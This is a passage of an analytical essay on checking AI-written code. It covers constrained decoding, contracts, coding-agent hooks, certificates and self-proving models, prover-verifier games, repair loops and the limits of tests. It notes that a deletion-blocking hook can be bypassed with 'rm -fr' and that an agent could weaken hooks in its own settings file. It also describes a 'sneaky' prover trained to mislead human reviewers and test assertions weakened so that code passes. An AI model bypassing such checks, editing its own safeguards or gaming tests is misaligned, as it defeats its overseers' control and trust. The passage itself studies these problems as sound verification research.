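| `:` | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| `[` | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The colon is still one and a half times as likely as the bracket. The constraint removes an option without adding information about which remaining option is better.

An ordinary compiler can't check code as a model writes it, because it rejects every unfinished program, including `for n in numbers`. The checker has to determine whether some continuation would make the program valid, and it has to be fast because it runs at every token. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) save time by letting the model pick a token first and checking only that one. If the token is illegal, they remove it and the model picks again. With the smallest model they tried, the first pick was legal 99.4% of the time.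 When they checked the whole vocabulary at every step, every task ran past a five-minute limit.

Because the rule checks only one token ahead, it can distort the choice between whole programs. Suppose a model begins a program in style A 90% of the time and in style B 10% of the time. Both beginnings are legal, but only 1% of the programs it would go on to write in style A are legal to the end, compared with all of those in style B. If you let the model write freely and threw away the illegal programs, about 8% of the remaining programs would be in style A. Under constrained decoding, 90% would be, and in nearly all of those the checker would have forced the model to change what it was going to write.

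### Adding types

Checking grammar catches few of the mistakes that models make in code. Mündler and his co-authors found that 94% of the compilation errors in their models' TypeScript were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that requires text, and only 6% were syntax errors. They therefore built a checker that tracks each variable's type and searches for ways to turn what the model has written into an expression of the type the program needs.

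In one example, a model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text. A comma would be grammatical, but the argument would still have the wrong type. The checker therefore blocks the comma and allows `.toString()`, which converts the number to text.

They tested the method on six open models. When the models wrote new programs or translated existing ones, compilation errors fell by 75.3% on the HumanEval benchmark and 52.1% on MBPP. Perfect enforcement of syntax alone would have removed only 9.0% and 4.9% of these errors. The share of programs that passed the tests rose by much less, a relative 3.5% for new programs and 5.0% for translations, though it rose by 37% when the task was to repair code that didn't compile. For Qwen2.5 32B, one of the strongest models, the pass rate for new HumanEval programs rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. Generation took 39% longer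 on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP.

Mündler and colleagues' checker covers only part of TypeScript. To estimate what full coverage would achieve, they kept every program that compiled without help and applied the constraint only when retrying the rest. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) applied the constraint to every program and got the opposite result. In all 24 combinations of model, benchmark and randomness setting, more programs passed the tests without the constraint, and the difference was statistically significant in all but two. At the least random setting, Qwen2.5 32B passed 82.3% of HumanEval tasks without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

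The damage came from the checker rejecting valid programs. It would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that one small model wrote. One of these called a function named `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript allows but the checker doesn't. With the constraint on, the model could write `is` but not the rest of the name, so it wrote `isNaN`, a built-in test for values that aren't numbers. The program compiled but no longer looked for palindromes.

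That program also shows why well-typed code can be wrong. Both functions take a number and return true or false, so a type checker accepts the swap, just as it accepts the faulty `largest`.

Biagiola and his colleagues' other experiment suggests that constraints are useful if they allow everything the language allows. They used TOML, a simple format for configuration files, and wrote a checker for its full grammar. With the checker, the share of exactly correct files rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for a model with 2 billion parameters and from 40.3% to 41.3% for one with 32 billion. It stayed at 62.5% for one with 80 billion, which already made hardly any syntax errors. But even a rule that looks trivial can push a model into text unlike anything it normally writes. When the researchers forbade the optional space before an equals sign, the largest model's score fell to 1.9%.

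An incomplete checker is therefore safest when used as in Mündler's experiment, in a second attempt after an ordinary compiler has rejected the first. On either attempt, the method needs token probabilities that most interfaces discard, so providers would have to build it in themselves. Mündler and colleagues report that by 2025 some had done so for JSON, a common format for structured data.

### Contracts on finished text

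A program can examine all of a model's output once it is complete. Leoveanu-Condrei's proposal adapts design by contract, an established practice in which programmers specify the conditions that the input and output of each part of a program must meet. The proposal puts a contract layer around every call to a model.

Suppose an application asks a model for the largest number in a list, instead of asking it to write a function that finds the number. The contract could require a non-empty list as input and a number as output, and test both halves of the postcondition for `largest`. If the list is `[-3, -1, -2]` and the model answers 0, the answer has the right type but fails because 0 isn't in the list. The layer adds an error message explaining this to a new prompt and asks again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

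Passing shows only that an answer meets the conditions the programmer wrote. In Leoveanu-Condrei's design, contract failures "never prevent system operation". If the last attempt fails, the application can return either a safe default or the raw, unverified answer. Returning the unverified answer suits a chatbot better than a payment system, where the programmer should choose the default.

Leoveanu-Condrei estimates how often a model will satisfy a contract by multiplying the pass rates of different groups of conditions, but acknowledges that the groups may not be independent. If three groups each pass 90% of the time, the estimate is 73%, but if they always fail on the same answers, the true rate is 90%. The paper describes the design but doesn't measure whether it makes answers more accurate.

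Some requirements involve too much reasoning for a short condition, but a solver can do that reasoning. Zhang and colleagues give the example of planning a meeting. David is free on Monday or Tuesday, Emma on Tuesday or Wednesday, and Alex on Tuesday or Thursday. A model translates this into constraints for Z3, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical statements. The first translation lists the days each person is free but doesn't rule out the other days, so Z3 could return Wednesday as a day when everyone can meet. With the missing constraints added, the only answer is Tuesday. The solver's logic is sound both times, but it can't detect that the model left something out of the translation.

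### Hooks in coding agents

Contracts check what a model writes, but an agent also takes actions, which can do harm before anyone reads the result. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, Claude Code can run users' own scripts before a tool call, after a successful one, and when the model finishes responding.

The main example in the documentation is a guard against deleting files. When the agent tries to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a directory, Claude Code first passes the command to a short script. The script finds the text `rm -rf` and returns "deny" with a reason, so Claude Code blocks the command and shows the model the reason. Because the script looks only for that exact text, the equivalent command `rm -fr` would get past it to the ordinary permission check.

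A hook can also run after each time the agent edits a file. The documentation's example runs a script that checks for style errors, but a hook could also run a compiler, a test suite or a prover. The agent can use a failure to see what to fix, but the hook doesn't undo the edit, which is already saved. To keep bad code out of the project's history, a team could instead run the tests before `git commit`, the command that records a change, and block the commit if any fail.

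A team can easily set this up so that it blocks nothing. A script reports its result with a number called an exit code, and 1 is the conventional code for failure. *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, an independent guide, warns that Claude Code blocks an action only on code 2 and carries on after code 1. If a team connected its test suite directly, a commit could therefore go through even though the tests had failed.

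The hook also has to be protected from the agent. Hooks for a single project are stored in a settings file inside it, and an agent with permission to edit that file could weaken them. Organisations can define hooks centrally, and neither users nor projects can switch those off in their own settings.

The blog post *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* sketches how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could run three formal verification tools after each edit to a Java file. If a tool finds a fault, the agent receives the error report and tries again. The idea comes from Forge, a system by Wei and colleagues, who had a model write control software for three robotic systems. According to the post, none of 30 attempts passed verification without feedback from the tools, while all 15 runs with feedback passed within two or three rounds and took 1.8 to 11.6 minutes.

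Those runs had more than one try, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the feedback. The programs were also short, at roughly 220 to 620 lines, and used a restricted form of Java that the tools could process. Still, attaching a prover let a model with no special architecture produce formally verified code.

### Does the architecture have to change?

A standard model has no component that calculates whether its output is correct. Its probabilities measure how well each token continues the text, and the patterns that probes find in its activations depend too much on the task to replace a check. However, a checker in the software around the model can still block a token, an answer or a command. Most of this software needs no cooperation from the model's developer.

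The best argument for a new architecture is that filtering is a wasteful way to get correct answers. If 1% of attempts are correct, even a perfect checker rejects about 99 for each one it accepts. A checker also needs a requirement it can evaluate, and many requests don't include one. If a model reached its answers through explicit symbolic steps, a checker could in principle follow them and reject a bad step early, even where it couldn't judge the answer itself.

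But a new architecture wouldn't get round Rice's theorem. A built-in checker would also be harder to trust than a separate one, because it would come from the same developer as the model, and perhaps the same training, and users would have to assess it again with each new model. Lean's kernel, by contrast, works with any model that can write a Lean proof. In Biagiola's results, moving an imperfect checker into the generation process also made good models worse, while an ordinary compiler at the end would have accepted their valid programs.

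The case for an outside checker is stronger for code and proofs. Even the critics work this way. Leoveanu-Condrei puts a contract layer around ordinary language models, and Zhang and colleagues connect them to solvers. An outside checker can still lack evidence, since a finished program rarely includes the reasons it should work. Developers can address that without a new architecture by training models to supply a certificate along with the answer.

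## Can a model deliver a proof with its answer?

If a model delivers a certificate with its answer, the checker doesn't need to know anything about the model. The idea is much older than language models. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula published *proof-carrying code*, a scheme for computers that have to run programs from unknown sources.

The receiver publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only the memory set aside for it. A stranger writes the program and a formal proof that it obeys the policy. When both arrive, the receiver's software works out from the program what must be true for it to be safe, and a small checker confirms that the proof establishes this. If someone alters the program on the way, the check will fail unless the proof also shows that the altered program is safe.

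The stranger does the hard part, finding the proof. The receiver has to trust the policy, the software that derives the statement, the proof checker and the description of the machine, but not the stranger or the stranger's compiler. A language model can therefore take the stranger's place without changing the scheme. But the proof covers only the policy, so the faulty `largest`, which never reads memory outside its list, could come with a valid proof of safety and still return 0 for `[-3, -1, -2]`.

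### A certificate you can check by hand

A certificate can also show that an answer is right. Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and adds that 53 = 212 − 159. The checker does three calculations:

- 212 ÷ 53 = 4, with no remainder.
- 159 ÷ 53 = 3, with no remainder.
- 212 − 159 = 53.

The two divisions show that 53 divides both 212 and 159. The subtraction shows that no larger number divides both, because any number that does must also divide their difference, 53, and so can't be larger than 53.

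No certificate exists for a wrong answer. If the model had answered 106, the second division would leave a remainder. If it had answered 1, both divisions would work, but the model would also have to write 1 as a multiple of 212 plus or minus a multiple of 159, which is impossible because every such combination is a multiple of 53.

In general, the certificate is a pair of integers called Bézout coefficients. Multiplying each of the original numbers by its coefficient and adding the products gives their greatest common divisor. The coefficients are often hard to guess but quick to check. For 240 and 46, whose greatest common divisor is 2, one pair is −9 and 47, since 47 × 46 is 2,162, 9 × 240 is 2,160, and the difference is 2.

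### Self-proving models

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained a small model to supply these coefficients. They call a model *self-proving* if it can usually convince a fixed, sound checker that its answers are right. Their definition uses two numbers:

- The soundness error, *s*, limits the checker's mistakes. For every question and every wrong answer, the chance that the checker accepts is at most *s*, even if the author has unlimited computing power and a copy of the checker's code.
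- The verifiability, *β*, measures the model's success. When questions come from a given source, the checker accepts at least a share *β* of the model's answers.

It follows that at least *β* − *s* of the model's answers are correct. For the divisor checker, *s* is zero.

A certificate like the one for 53 is a single message. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares checking one to reading a proof in a book, where the reader can't ask questions. The definition also allows an *interactive proof*, in which the checker asks questions and can choose them at random. Suppose you are colour-blind, and a friend claims that two balls that look identical to you have different colours. You hide the balls behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them again and ask whether you swapped them. If your friend can see a difference, they will always be right,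 but if they are bluffing, they have to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

*State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, cites Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe this class is much larger than NP. But the theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, and a real model may be unable to find the proof.

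The experiment used pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and a model with 6.3 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Amit and her colleagues trained it in several ways. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates examples of a question, the right answer and a proof the checker accepts. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model writes its own proofs, and training reinforces those the checker accepts. Reinforcement learning works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, so it has to start from a model trained on transcripts. In the most successful version, the transcripts also included intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to calculate the coefficients.

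| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained on plain transcripts often gave the right answer with a wrong proof. Reinforcement learning helped but took four million rounds of training, while each transcript method took 100,000. The models trained on intermediate steps also proved answers for pairs that needed more steps than their examples had shown, so they had learned to do more than copy the algorithm line by line.

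The table also shows the difference between average accuracy and a guarantee for each answer. Out of 1,000 questions, the last model would answer about 986 correctly and prove 960 of them. A user could rely on those 960. Of the 40 answers the checker rejects, about 26 would be correct but have bad proofs, and about 14 would be wrong. The model trained only on answers would make just two mistakes, but its user couldn't tell which two.

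Euclid's algorithm finds a greatest common divisor and the coefficients almost instantly, so nobody needs a language model for that task. The method also requires a person to write a sound checker for each task, and Amit and her colleagues had to train a separate model for each. Training examples are also hard to produce when proofs are hard to find. One solution is to choose the proof first and build the question from it, for example by multiplying primes to get a number whose factors are known. But a model trained this way might learn patterns in how the questions were generated instead of a general skill.

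Amit and colleagues report that other researchers have since applied their reinforcement-learning method to full-scale language models, where it is now widely used under the name *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*. That method often checks answers only during training, which raises the model's average accuracy but gives the user no certificate. Models that write proofs in Lean or Rocq are closer to the original idea. For programs, verified-programming benchmarks in effect measure *β*.

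### Proving which model answered

A self-proving model's proof shows that the model's output for the question *x* equals the right answer, written as *f*θ(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) in an MIT lecture on these models. A cryptographic *proof of inference* can also come with a model's answer, but it shows only that a particular model, given *x*, produced the output *y*, or *f*θ(*x*) = *y*.

The provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's parameters in advance, then attaches to each output a proof that a model with that fingerprint computed it. The customer can check the proof without seeing the parameters or running the model. This would catch a provider that charges for a large model but runs a smaller one. But if the advertised model mistakenly writes `best = 0`, the provider can still attach a valid proof, because the proof shows only which model produced the output, not whether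 the output is correct.

Interactive proofs can support the claim that a particular model produced an answer or the claim that the answer is correct. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) notes that the definition of interactive proofs extends to proofs that any function *f* gives the value *y* for an input *x*. For a proof of inference, *f* is the model, which the provider can specify completely. For a proof of correctness, *f* has to define the right answer, and for many requests nobody has such a definition.

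### Training for a weaker checker

When nobody can write a checker by hand, researchers can train one. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using school maths problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict from a written solution whether the answer was right. A larger model, the prover, wrote the solutions. Training rewarded it for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. Each round trained the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones.

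Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions were right more often. People checking those solutions under time pressure also judged them more accurately, even though the training had used only the small model's verdicts. When Kirchner and his co-authors instead trained a model only to get the right answer, it scored higher, but people found its solutions hard to check.

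The same training made people worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so it also produced a model that is good at misleading human reviewers. A developer would have to keep that model away from users.

This method provides much weaker assurance than a hand-written checker. The paper proves that its idealised training game has a stable outcome exactly when the checker is sound and the prover always convinces it with correct answers. But the proof allows the prover to be any function, and training real models is not guaranteed to reach that outcome. The experiments tested soundness only against a limited set of attacks. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), by Hammond and Adam-Day, which also studies trained verifiers, argues that the underlying protocol has important theoretical limitations. Human checkers are fallible too, but the classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every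 check exactly, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

Making solutions easy to check also reduced accuracy. Kirchner and his colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained to write checkable solutions got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correct answers.

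Kim and Lee tried to avoid this by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. The solver scored 57.0% on a set of school maths problems, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A single model trained to do both jobs scored 22.3%, though they suspect it did badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof. The translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

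### Generate, check and repair

A model's first attempt at a certificate often fails, so developers usually run the model in a loop. The model writes a program or proof, a checker reports any errors, and the model tries again using the report.

A sound checker remains reliable even when an agent makes many attempts. If a checker accepts 5% of wrong outputs, an agent that keeps trying will eventually get one accepted. This can't happen if the checker's soundness error, the chance that it accepts a proof of a wrong answer, is zero. Even if the soundness error is one in a million, an agent that makes 1,000 attempts to prove a wrong answer has at most about a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding.

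Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, calculate how long the loop should take. They divide the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants, and having a solver complete the proof. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability *δ*, and after a failure the model retries the same stage. If *E* is the expected number of attempts at one stage, then:

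*E* = 1 + (1 − *δ*)*E*, so *E* = 1/*δ*

Each attempt at a stage fails with probability 1 − *δ*, and the model must then try that stage again. Four stages therefore take 4/*δ* attempts on average. If *δ* is only a lower bound on each stage's chance of success, the average is at most 4/*δ*. When *δ* is 0.25, the average is 16, and about one run in 40 takes more than 32 attempts.

The theorem's arithmetic is right, but its assumptions are doubtful. Dantas and his co-authors ran 90,000 simulated trials and found that the average closely matched the formula. The results were bound to agree because the simulations drew the number of attempts at each stage from the same probability distribution that the theorem assumes. The trials involved no language model or verifier.

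The estimate of 16 attempts assumes that a failure never sends the model back to an earlier stage. But no choice of invariants will complete the proof for the faulty `largest`, so the model has to return to the code. In the extreme case where every failure sends it back to the beginning, four stages with a 25% chance of success each take 340 attempts on average.

The formula also assumes that *δ* is the same on every attempt. Dantas and colleagues cite published success rates between 36% and 88% to show what values are realistic. For example, Baldur, a system that writes proofs for Isabelle, proved 47.9% of theorems in a single attempt. This could mean that every theorem has a 47.9% chance on each attempt, or that Baldur always proves the same 47.9% and never proves the rest. Variation between tasks can greatly raise the average number of attempts. If *δ* is 0.45 for half the tasks and 0.05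 for the other half, its average is still 0.25, but the average number of attempts is 44.

Most importantly, the theorem's guarantee that the loop will finish requires *δ* to be greater than zero, which assumes that the model can do the task. If the checker is sound, *δ* is zero for a false claim because no proof exists, and the loop runs until someone stops it. The same happens if a proof exists but the model can't find it.

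The formula is still useful for setting a time limit. Suppose that 10% of tasks are impossible and *δ* is 0.25 for the rest. If a run hasn't finished after 32 attempts, the chance that its task is impossible has risen to about 82%, and a person should probably look at the claim itself.

### When the model also writes the specification

Most requests to a model come in ordinary language, so someone has to write the specification before the loop can start. If the model writes both the specification and the code, both may contain the same misunderstanding. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng et al., 2024) looks for such mistakes by comparing three descriptions of the same function: the code, its formal annotations, and a plain-English summary (the docstring). It checks each pair in both directions, for a total of six checks.

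One check is ordinary formal verification. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, tests whether the code satisfies the annotations. In the other five, GPT-4 reconstructs one description from another, and the system compares the result with the original. To compare two sets of annotations, Dafny tries to prove that they are equivalent. To compare two programs, the system runs both on a set of inputs. GPT-4 itself judges whether two docstrings mean the same thing.

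Their running example is again the largest number in a list. If the annotations required only that no number in the list be greater than the result, the faulty `largest` would meet that requirement and pass the Dafny check. But if GPT-4 wrote a correct function from the docstring, that function would return −1 for `[-3, -1, -2]`, where the faulty one returns 0. The comparison would reveal the bug, provided the test inputs included a list of negative numbers.

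Clover accepted 87% of the correct programs and none of the deliberately incorrect ones in a textbook-level set that Sun and her co-authors designed. It also found six incorrect programs in MBPP-DFY-50, an existing human-written set, while accepting 89% of the correct ones. But the checks compare the three descriptions only with one another, so all six can pass if the docstring misstates what the user asked for and the other two descriptions agree with it.

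The Formal Context Protocol (FCP) starts from the user's request instead (Shashank, 2026). Two language models translate the request into formal rules without seeing the code or each other's work. Solvers then check whether the code obeys both sets of rules, whether the two sets mean the same thing, and whether any program could obey all the rules at once. FCP's reports, inspired by proof-carrying code, list the requirements a program meets, with evidence, and the questions that only the user can answer.

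In one test, the request was for an online checkout. Orders of $50 or more were to ship free, and customers were never to pay less because they had put something else in the cart. These rules conflict, because shipping brings the bill for a $49.99 cart to $54.98, which is more than the $50.00 that a slightly fuller cart would cost. Three Claude models wrote the function. All of them mentioned the conflict, and each resolved it differently:

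- One kept free shipping from $50, so adding a cent's worth of goods could lower the bill.
- One charged $4.98 for shipping on a $50.00 cart.
- One cut the shipping fee to two cents on a $49.98 cart.

Each wrote between 134 and 745 tests, and its code passed every test it expected to pass. FCP found the conflicting pair of carts before any code existed and prompted for a decision on which rule should take precedence.

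In ten coding tasks, each with a planted conflict, the models' code violated 33 requirements but passed the models' own tests every time. FCP wrongly certified three of the 33. On four hardware designs, model-written assertions that were then formally proved would have certified 56 of 244 violated requirements, while FCP certified none.

All three errors came from a gift-card task. The request capped the balance at $500, offered a $5 bonus on large loads, and didn't specify whether the bonus counted towards the cap. Both translations and all three programs counted it, contrary to the literal wording. Shashank then added another translator and instructed it to use the reading not yet used. This removed the three errors, but over the ten tasks it also withheld 12 of 87 correct certificates. A rule that he wrote after seeing these results withheld only three.

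Disagreement between translators was a much more reliable sign of error than agreement was of correctness. In the hardware study, all 45 disagreements revealed a real error, while two of the 11 agreements were wrong.

For code, FCP first runs the program on a large but finite set of inputs. If it can translate the program into logic, it then tries to prove that each requirement holds for every input. Of 1,535 requirements that had passed on the finite set, it proved 1,517, proved 11 only up to a limited number of calls, and found violations of the other seven. Four of those 11 turned out to be false for longer sequences of calls. A second solver confirmed every proof.

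These results come from small programs, with defects that Shashank planted himself, and every model was a version of Claude. FCP also leaves a lot for people to decide. On the correct hardware designs, it accepted only 7 to 31 of 104 formal readings without review, depending on how strict the rule was. For the checkout, it certified 9 of 27 combinations of requirement and program before someone resolved the conflict. Shashank counted these decisions but didn't measure how long people took to make them.

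On short requests, FCP did worse than simply telling the model to ask questions before coding. Shashank also ran FCP on 60 rewrites of 20 programming problems, which someone else had made ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. FCP managed to review 53 of them and asked a question backed by a solver's result about 34. Given only the instruction to ask questions first, the same model asked about 56 of the 60.

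## How much do tests and human review catch?

Very little software comes with a certificate of any kind. Most AI-written code is tested and perhaps reviewed by a person, and both checks miss some faults. The number is hard to measure because no one records a fault that passes every check until it causes trouble.

### What a clean test run supports

If a program fails on a share *ε* of all inputs, it passes *n* randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues use this formula in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* to show how easily random tests miss a rare bug. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 will pass 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time.

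The same formula limits how often a program is likely to fail after a clean run. Take the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *ε*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *ε*, ln(1 − *ε*) is almost exactly −*ε*, so:

*ε* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, if a program passes all *n* tests, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 3,000 tests without a failure, that limit is one input in a thousand. A program with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000. But a service that handles a million requests a day could still have up to 1,000 failures a day at that limit, and lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure. If one of the *n* tests fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

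The rule holds only if the tester draws inputs the way users do. Suppose someone tests the faulty `largest` function on lists of 20 numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Only about one such list in a million is entirely negative, so 3,000 tests have a 0.3% chance of including one. The function will almost certainly pass, and the tester will correctly conclude that it rarely fails on lists like these. But someone who uses it to find the highest January temperature in Yakutsk, where it stays below 0°C all month, will get 0 every time.

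The tests also have to be new after each repair. If an agent runs 3,000 tests, repairs whatever fails and reruns the same 3,000 until they all pass, the final run is weak evidence of how the software handles other inputs, so the agent would need 3,000 new tests. The rule counts only failures that the test oracle detects.

Fuzz testing deliberately favours odd inputs that are likely to cause failures, so it is good at finding bugs but unsuitable for estimating how often users will meet them. The 100 billion fuzzing runs of Bun's parsers therefore can't be converted into a failure rate for Bun's users.

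Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that tests chosen by a person can be much better than random ones at catching the kinds of bug that person has in mind. A tester who thinks of negative numbers needs only one test to catch the fault in `largest`. The bugs that last are the ones nobody thinks to test for. One of their examples is the binary search in Java's standard library, which found the midpoint between two positions by adding them and dividing by two. For very large arrays, the sum was too big for the variable that held it. The bug went unnoticed for nearly a decade because no test used a large enough array.

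Bugs can be hard to find because of their timing as well as their size. Antithesis, a company that sells testing software, describes one in SQLite, a widely used database with a reputation for very few bugs. The bug had existed since 2010 and appeared only when two operations collided within a very short interval. SQLite's developers never saw it occur on its own and had to write special code to trigger it before they could confirm their fix.

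### Anthropic's API migration

A large test suite can be very misleading even when most of its tests pass. In November 2026 Anthropic finished moving its Messages API, through which customers' programs and its own apps reach Claude, from Python to Rust. Traffic had grown about 1,800-fold since early 2024, and Rust needs much less processor time per request. According to Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026), Claude wrote a first version of the central part in about a week. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that getting it ready for customers took months of testing and human review. The finished version uses about 70% less processor time.

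The new version passed about 98% of the tests. But when Anthropic compared its outputs with the old version's on inputs from production, only about a quarter matched.

An audit also found more than 100 weakened assertions. An assertion is the line in a test that compares the program's result with the correct one. If a test required `largest` to return −1 for `[-3, -1, -2]`, and someone changed it to accept any whole number, the faulty version would pass. A pass rate means little if the tests can be changed to suit the code. Bun's translation was safer in this respect because its test suite did not change.

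A single small difference in something that most responses contain could make the match rate low, and some differences might not matter to anyone. So the low rate doesn't mean that three-quarters of customers' requests would have failed. All the differences were still worth investigating, because people who use a live system come to rely on its untested and undocumented quirks.

Anthropic therefore used the old API as the oracle, and teams of Claude agents found and fixed the differences between the two versions. The great advantage of this method, called differential testing, was that the inputs here came from real use, as the rule of three requires. But comparing against the old version preserves its bugs, and it can't test features the old version lacked or kinds of requests that customers haven't started sending.

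Anthropic gives Bun as an example of a project where checking was easier than generating, and its own API as one where generating was easier. Anthropic sells the model that did the work, so it has an incentive to emphasise the week of writing over the months of checking, which makes its account of the checking fairly credible. Unlike most new software, the migration could be checked against an existing working version.

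### Audits of benchmark tests

Much of what people know about AI coding ability comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with tests attached. Several research groups have audited those tests by adding more of them or by examining the solutions that passed. Amrollahi and colleagues list the results:

- HumanEval, a set of short functions: in 2023 an expanded test suite rejected about a third of the solutions that had passed the original.
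- SWE-Bench, in which a model fixes real bugs in open-source projects: a 2024 audit flagged 55% of the passing solutions it examined as suspicious.
- SWE-Bench again: in 2025, extra tests written by a language model exposed 92 wrong fixes and showed that published scores were 6 to 7 points too high.

"Suspicious" is a broader category than "wrong", so the second figure isn't an error rate. The first means that at most about two-thirds of the accepted solutions were right. These audits examined models that are now old, and better models presumably make fewer of these mistakes. But the audits were about the tests, which don't get stronger when models improve. Amrollahi and colleagues also worry that models trained to pass tests may learn to write whatever passes, including many incorrect programs.

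They propose requiring a proof of correctness along with the code. To see what this would change, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 342 small tasks in Lean from two benchmarks, Verina and VeriBench, each with a formal specification. A program first had to compile and pass the benchmark's tests. The model then had up to 50 attempts to prove that its program met the specification and, if those failed, up to 50 to prove that it didn't.

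| Outcome | Verina, Opus 4.6 | Verina, GPT-5.1 | VeriBench, Opus 4.6 | VeriBench, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't compile | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |
| Failed the tests | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Passed, then proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed, then proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed, with no proof either way | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |

Of the 382 programs that passed the tests, the models proved 66 correct and none wrong, and left 316 undecided. The experiment measures how often a model can prove that a passing program is correct. Amrollahi and colleagues say that it doesn't estimate how often tests are wrong, and that most of the undecided programs are plausibly correct because the tasks were simple and the models strong.

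They add that a model may find it harder to prove a program wrong than to prove it right, because it has to guess an input on which the program fails. That is true of a formal proof, but where a computer can evaluate the specification on a given input, testing is an easier way to look for mistakes. Running each undecided program on a few million generated inputs would have shown whether many of them had faults the original tests missed.

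On VeriBench, the harder benchmark, the tests rejected 113 of the 217 programs that compiled, or just over half.

Six bugs from SWE-Bench projects, which Amrollahi and colleagues translated into Lean, are better evidence that tests miss faults. In each case, the maintainers had accepted the faulty code and fixed it later. A formal specification could distinguish the faulty version from the fixed one, but the project's own tests couldn't. The researchers chose these bugs to illustrate particular kinds of mistake, so the six cases show that such bugs exist in well-tested projects, but not how common they are. Somebody also had to write each specification, and knowing the bug must have made that easier.

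### Tests that models write for themselves

Most projects don't come with ready-made tests, as benchmarks do, and an agent often writes the tests along with the code. The software engineer Dan Luu measured how well this works in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*. He gave agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the public specification of Zstd, a data compression format, and asked them to implement it in Rust. Some agents got no further instructions, while others had to use a named technique or tool, such as fuzzing, Lean, or test-driven development (writing each test before the code that has to pass it). Luu then ran every program on tests that the agents hadn't seen.

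At the higher of two effort settings, the agents' programs generally passed the agents' own tests, but only about 77% passed all of Luu's tests. Many of the agents' tests were poor. For example, one feature of Zstd uses four separate streams of data, and agents tested it with four identical streams, so a program that mixed up their order would have passed.

Luu found that telling agents which technique to use mostly didn't help. Agents asked to use formal methods mostly proved irrelevant properties. In property-based testing, the tester states a general rule and a tool generates inputs to try to break it. Agents asked to use this method relied on completely random data, much of which the program rejected as invalid before reaching the code worth testing. Agents given no extra instructions performed well above average.

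Luu repeated the experiment with a newer model in *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*. At the lower effort setting, the share of fully correct programs rose from about 63% to over 99%, and the cost of each fell from $3.50 to $1. The new model also wrote better tests. When Luu asked it to use fuzzing, it generated structured inputs that reached more of the code and found real bugs. He couldn't tell whether the better tests improved the programs, because almost all were correct whatever technique the agents used.

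Luu therefore tried a much harder task, rebuilding the document converter Pandoc. After an average of about 14 rounds of work, no technique had produced a program that passed every hidden test, and Luu notes that those tests are incomplete. Many techniques now did better than no instructions. Differential testing seemed to make agents look more carefully at what the program was supposed to do. Test-driven development did badly again.

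Luu warns against reading much into the ranking. He ran each technique only 25 times, at a total list price of about $90,000, and his earlier experiments showed that trivial changes to a prompt can alter the result. The difference between the two models on Zstd is much larger and easier to trust. Within a few months, agents went from often fooling themselves on that task to almost never doing so, and the problem now occurs on bigger programs.

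### Bugs that don't cause a crash

Fuzzers and similar tools work on almost any software because they check for faults that no program should have, such as crashing or using memory that doesn't belong to it. A logic bug breaks a rule specific to the program and usually doesn't cause a crash. The fault in `largest` is a logic bug. A fuzzer could run the function on a billion lists of negative numbers and report nothing, because the function returns 0 each time without raising an error.

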